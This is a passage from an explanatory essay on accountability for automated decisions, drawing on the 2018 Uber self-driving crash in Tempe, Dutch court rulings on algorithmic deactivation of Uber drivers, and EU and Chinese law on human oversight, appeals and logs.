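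She doesn't think this happens after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the *New York Times* blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news at once and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

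A self-driving Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

#### What the investigators found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and at other moments as an unknown object and a cyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not avoid it. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard only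 to soften a crash, so hard braking depended on Vasquez. She had been looking down for about five seconds, and her phone records show that a television programme was streaming. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's test division had removed or neglected most of the things that could have made up for an inattentive driver:

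- **Emergency braking.** Volvo's own system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because their radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.
- **A second employee.** Uber had stopped putting two people in each car.
- **Checks on drivers.** A camera filmed the person in the driver's seat, but managers rarely watched the recordings.
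- **Safety staff.** The division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB also criticised Arizona, which let companies test such cars without first reviewing their safety plans.

#### Who was prosecuted

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her letter gave no reasons, and she sent the rest of the case back to the first office. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

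Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television programme played on another phone. They argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only".

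Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly, because she had some control. At 45 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 200 feet to stop, and Herzberg was 350 feet away when the software first detected her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

But Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do badly. She had already completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and the NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of trusting automation too much. Uber could have predicted that some driver would eventually look away. Holding Vasquez responsible for using her phone is reasonable, but criminally charging only her is much less reasonable, because the NTSB traced the death to decisions by managers and state officials as well as by Vasquez and Herzberg.

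### What the law offers in December 2026

European law has no single rule about automated decisions. A person's rights depend on whether the software made a decision about them personally, what kind of system it was, and whether they work for the company that runs it.

#### Decisions about a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person (Levitina, 2024, *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*). It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an exception applies, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

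Article 22 does not apply to most of the loops on roads and in warehouses, because turning a light green or ordering milk is not a decision about a particular person. It does matter when a camera's finding leads to a fine for a household or when a platform removes a driver.

The best-known test involved drivers whom Uber removed from its app for suspected fraud. Software looked for suspicious behaviour, and the company removed a driver only if two members of its risk team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this as human involvement. In a separate case against Ola, another taxi app, the same court ordered the company to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe that as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

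The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of Uber's reviewers in April 2023. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but nobody had spoken to the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown the staff's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". But the same summary ends by stating that people were meaningfully involved, which may be a confusion with the 2021 ruling. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* supports the first version and adds that the court did not let Uber withhold the explanation by citing trade secrets.

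The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the drivers and let them see the personal data behind them so that they could check it, but it did not restore their accounts. That October, another ruling found that Uber had not fully complied, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) puts the penalty at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. In an earlier case, which Uber lost by default, an Amsterdam court had ordered the company to restore drivers' accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Drivers who depend on the income would probably prefer reinstatement to access to their data.

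A much larger penalty may have followed, but the source, Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, is a vendor's blog post, which is weak support for a figure that size. The post is still right that, legally, offering an appeal afterwards doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended Article 22 to some suppliers in December 2023. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, it held that calculating a person's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company that supplies fraud scores to a delivery platform might therefore share responsibility with the platform.

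#### Delivery riders and other platform workers

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million over its handling of more than 35,000 riders' data. The investigation followed the death of a 26-year-old rider, Sebastian Galassi, in a road accident in Florence in 2022. After he died, the company sent him an automatic message saying it had closed his account for breaking its terms.

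The Garante ordered the company to rewrite such messages, give riders a way to reach a person and contest decisions, and check regularly that its software's results were accurate. A reviewer who had looked at Galassi's case might have stopped the message. The regular checks could find errors that no individual rider would notice, such as unfair customer ratings that lower many riders' scores.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is more specific than the GDPR. It requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and requires companies to assess at least every two years how their automated systems affect workers. The staff who carry out these assessments must have the training and authority to override the software, and the directive protects them from dismissal for using that authority. This protection addresses one of the EDPS's conditions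 for effective review, that the reviewer is free to refuse.

Workers can ask for an explanation, and the company must give written reasons for some decisions, including closing an account. If a worker asks for a review, the company must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these duties into national law. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a rider in a country that missed the deadline usually can't sue a platform for breaking the directive itself. Courts there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the European Commission can take the government to court.

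#### Traffic, water and waste under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. Under Article 14, the designers of a high-risk system must make it possible for people to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

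The list includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that protects people or property, or that endangers them if it fails. Software that closes a flooding underpass probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether software that shortens queues does, especially if a separate controller enforces the minimum green times. A system that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act, which could exclude much of an older system such as SCATS.

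The list doesn't include rubbish collection, sorting plants or ordinary logistics. A system used in these areas can still be high-risk for another reason, such as assigning work to drivers based on their behaviour. EU machinery rules apply to a sorting robot whether or not it uses AI.

| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act's high-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a green light | No | Only if the software is a safety component |
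| Closing a flooded underpass | No | Probably, if the software counts as AI |
| Ordering milk for a shop | No | No |
| Fining a household over its recycling | Yes, if no person really decides | Not as waste management |
| Closing a delivery rider's account | Yes, if no person really decides | Yes, as a decision about work |

The Act lets people demand an explanation when a listed high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them, but not when the system manages road traffic or utilities. Public bodies also don't have to assess how those systems affect fundamental rights, although they must do so for other high-risk systems. A city could therefore meet every duty for its traffic software without owing the people at the crossing an explanation under the Act.

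#### Compensation when several companies are at fault

A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide the bill among themselves. In the invented crash, the pedestrian could claim from the carmaker without working out how much of the fault lay with its model supplier.

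The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property. It would not help a rider who lost a week's pay because software blocked his account by mistake.

#### China's rules on delivery times

China also gives people rights over individual decisions. Under its Personal Information Protection Law, they can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and can refuse one made by software alone. But Chinese regulators have also intervened in the software's targets. In July 2021 they told food-delivery platforms to stop judging riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to set more moderate targets for delivery times and other performance measures.

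A European reviewer could restore the account of a rider whom the software penalised for lateness and still leave the deadline that made him late unchanged. The Chinese instruction addresses the deadline itself, but riders get more time only if regulators enforce it.

### Does a signature restore accountability?

The case for requiring a person's signature is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for a decision. The argument makes sense when the signer has time, information and the power to refuse. An engineer who signs off a new timing plan after a week's work can explain it to a councillor, and her employer can reasonably hold her responsible for it.

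Human sign-off did much less for the drivers in the Amsterdam case. Two members of staff had to agree on each case, but Uber couldn't show that they had really investigated it. In Tempe, having a person in the car gave prosecutors someone to charge but did not prevent Herzberg's death.

Adding a human reviewer can leave people with fewer rights. Levitina warns that a company may add one, claim that its decisions are no longer fully automated, and so stop telling people that software is involved. People who don't know this are unlikely to challenge the software. DLA Piper adds that a reviewer may have to justify disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it, which makes approval easier.

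#### A signature compared with an appeal

An appeal may correct more mistakes than a check before the account is closed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform's software recommends closing 1,000 drivers' accounts a month for fraud, and 50 of the drivers are innocent. If a member of staff spends five minutes on each case and sees only the software's evidence, they might catch 5 of the 50 mistakes. If the software closes the accounts and drivers can appeal to someone who hears their side, 30 of the innocent drivers might appeal and 27 get their accounts back. In this example, 95 drivers who did commit fraud would also appeal.

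| | Signature on every case | Appeal with a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a person considers | 1,000 | 125 |
| Time per case | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Staff time | 83 hours | 63 hours |
| Innocent drivers who get to keep or recover their accounts | 5 | 27 |

The appeal does better because the driver brings evidence that the software lacked. But 23 innocent drivers still lose their accounts, most of them because they never complain, and the 27 who win have lost income while they waited. Hearing all 1,000 drivers before closing any account would protect more innocent drivers, but it would take 500 hours at half an hour each. That may be justified when the decision takes away someone's living. A less time-consuming compromise would be to let drivers keep working until the hearing unless they seemed dangerous, though some would go on committing fraud in the meantime.

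Appeals work badly when the person hearing them has the same faulty information as the software, as George Han found when he contested his New York parking tickets. If ten drivers win appeals because of the same error, the company should also look for everyone else the error affected, including those who didn't complain.

#### Logs and who reads them

An appeal is hard to decide without a record of the data the system had at the time. It is practical to record every decision, even when there are too many to review. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. At 45,000 signal cycles an hour, Dublin's traffic lights would produce about 200 million records in that time. At 200 bytes each, they would take up about 40 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

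Someone still has to review the logs. Uber filmed its test drivers, and the footage could have shown managers that a driver was using a phone. After Herzberg's death, the company began monitoring drivers' attention as they drove and put a second person back in the car.

Norval and colleagues point out that logs are a form of surveillance, and that a company may be reluctant to collect evidence that others could use against it. A city can't expect a supplier to volunteer such evidence after an accident, so the contract should give the city the right to see the logs. DLA Piper suggests that buyers also settle in advance who can pause the system and how quickly.

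#### A duty on the organisation in charge

In the Amsterdam appeal, it mattered that Uber had the burden of proof, because Uber could see what happened in Kraków and the drivers couldn't. Uber lost because it could not show that its staff had done more than approve the software's findings. Green's proposal would require that kind of evidence before a public agency starts to use a system.

DLA Piper recommends that organisations track how often reviewers override the software and how often appeals succeed. Neither number is enough alone. A very low override rate may mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking. A high success rate for appeals is a clearer warning, particularly if reviewers had approved the same cases earlier.

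When several organisations are involved in a loop, the person affected should have to deal with only one of them. If a council runs the traffic lights, it should answer complaints about them, pay when it is at fault and recover the money from a supplier if the supplier caused the problem. The council chose the supplier and wrote the contract, so it is in a better position than a resident to find out whether a sensor, a map or a model failed. It can't do this well if it has given up access to the data or the power to change the settings.

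Some of the most important decisions are individually too small for anyone to approve or appeal. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of a 2026 claim against Uber, alleges that software sets drivers' pay and assigns rides with no human involvement. Consultants working for the foundation that brought the claim estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch sample earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These figures come from one side of the case, but they show how large the total could be even if each ride made a difference of only a euro or two. No reviewer could approve every ride offer, and few drivers would appeal a single one, but a collective claim lets a court examine the formula behind all of them.

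Pedestrians have an even weaker claim to an appeal, because no one has made a decision about them individually. Someone who waits an extra minute at a crossing can't recover the time, but she can ask the council to change the setting, as people did at Dublin's Blackhorse junction. To do so, the council has to know which of its settings made her wait.
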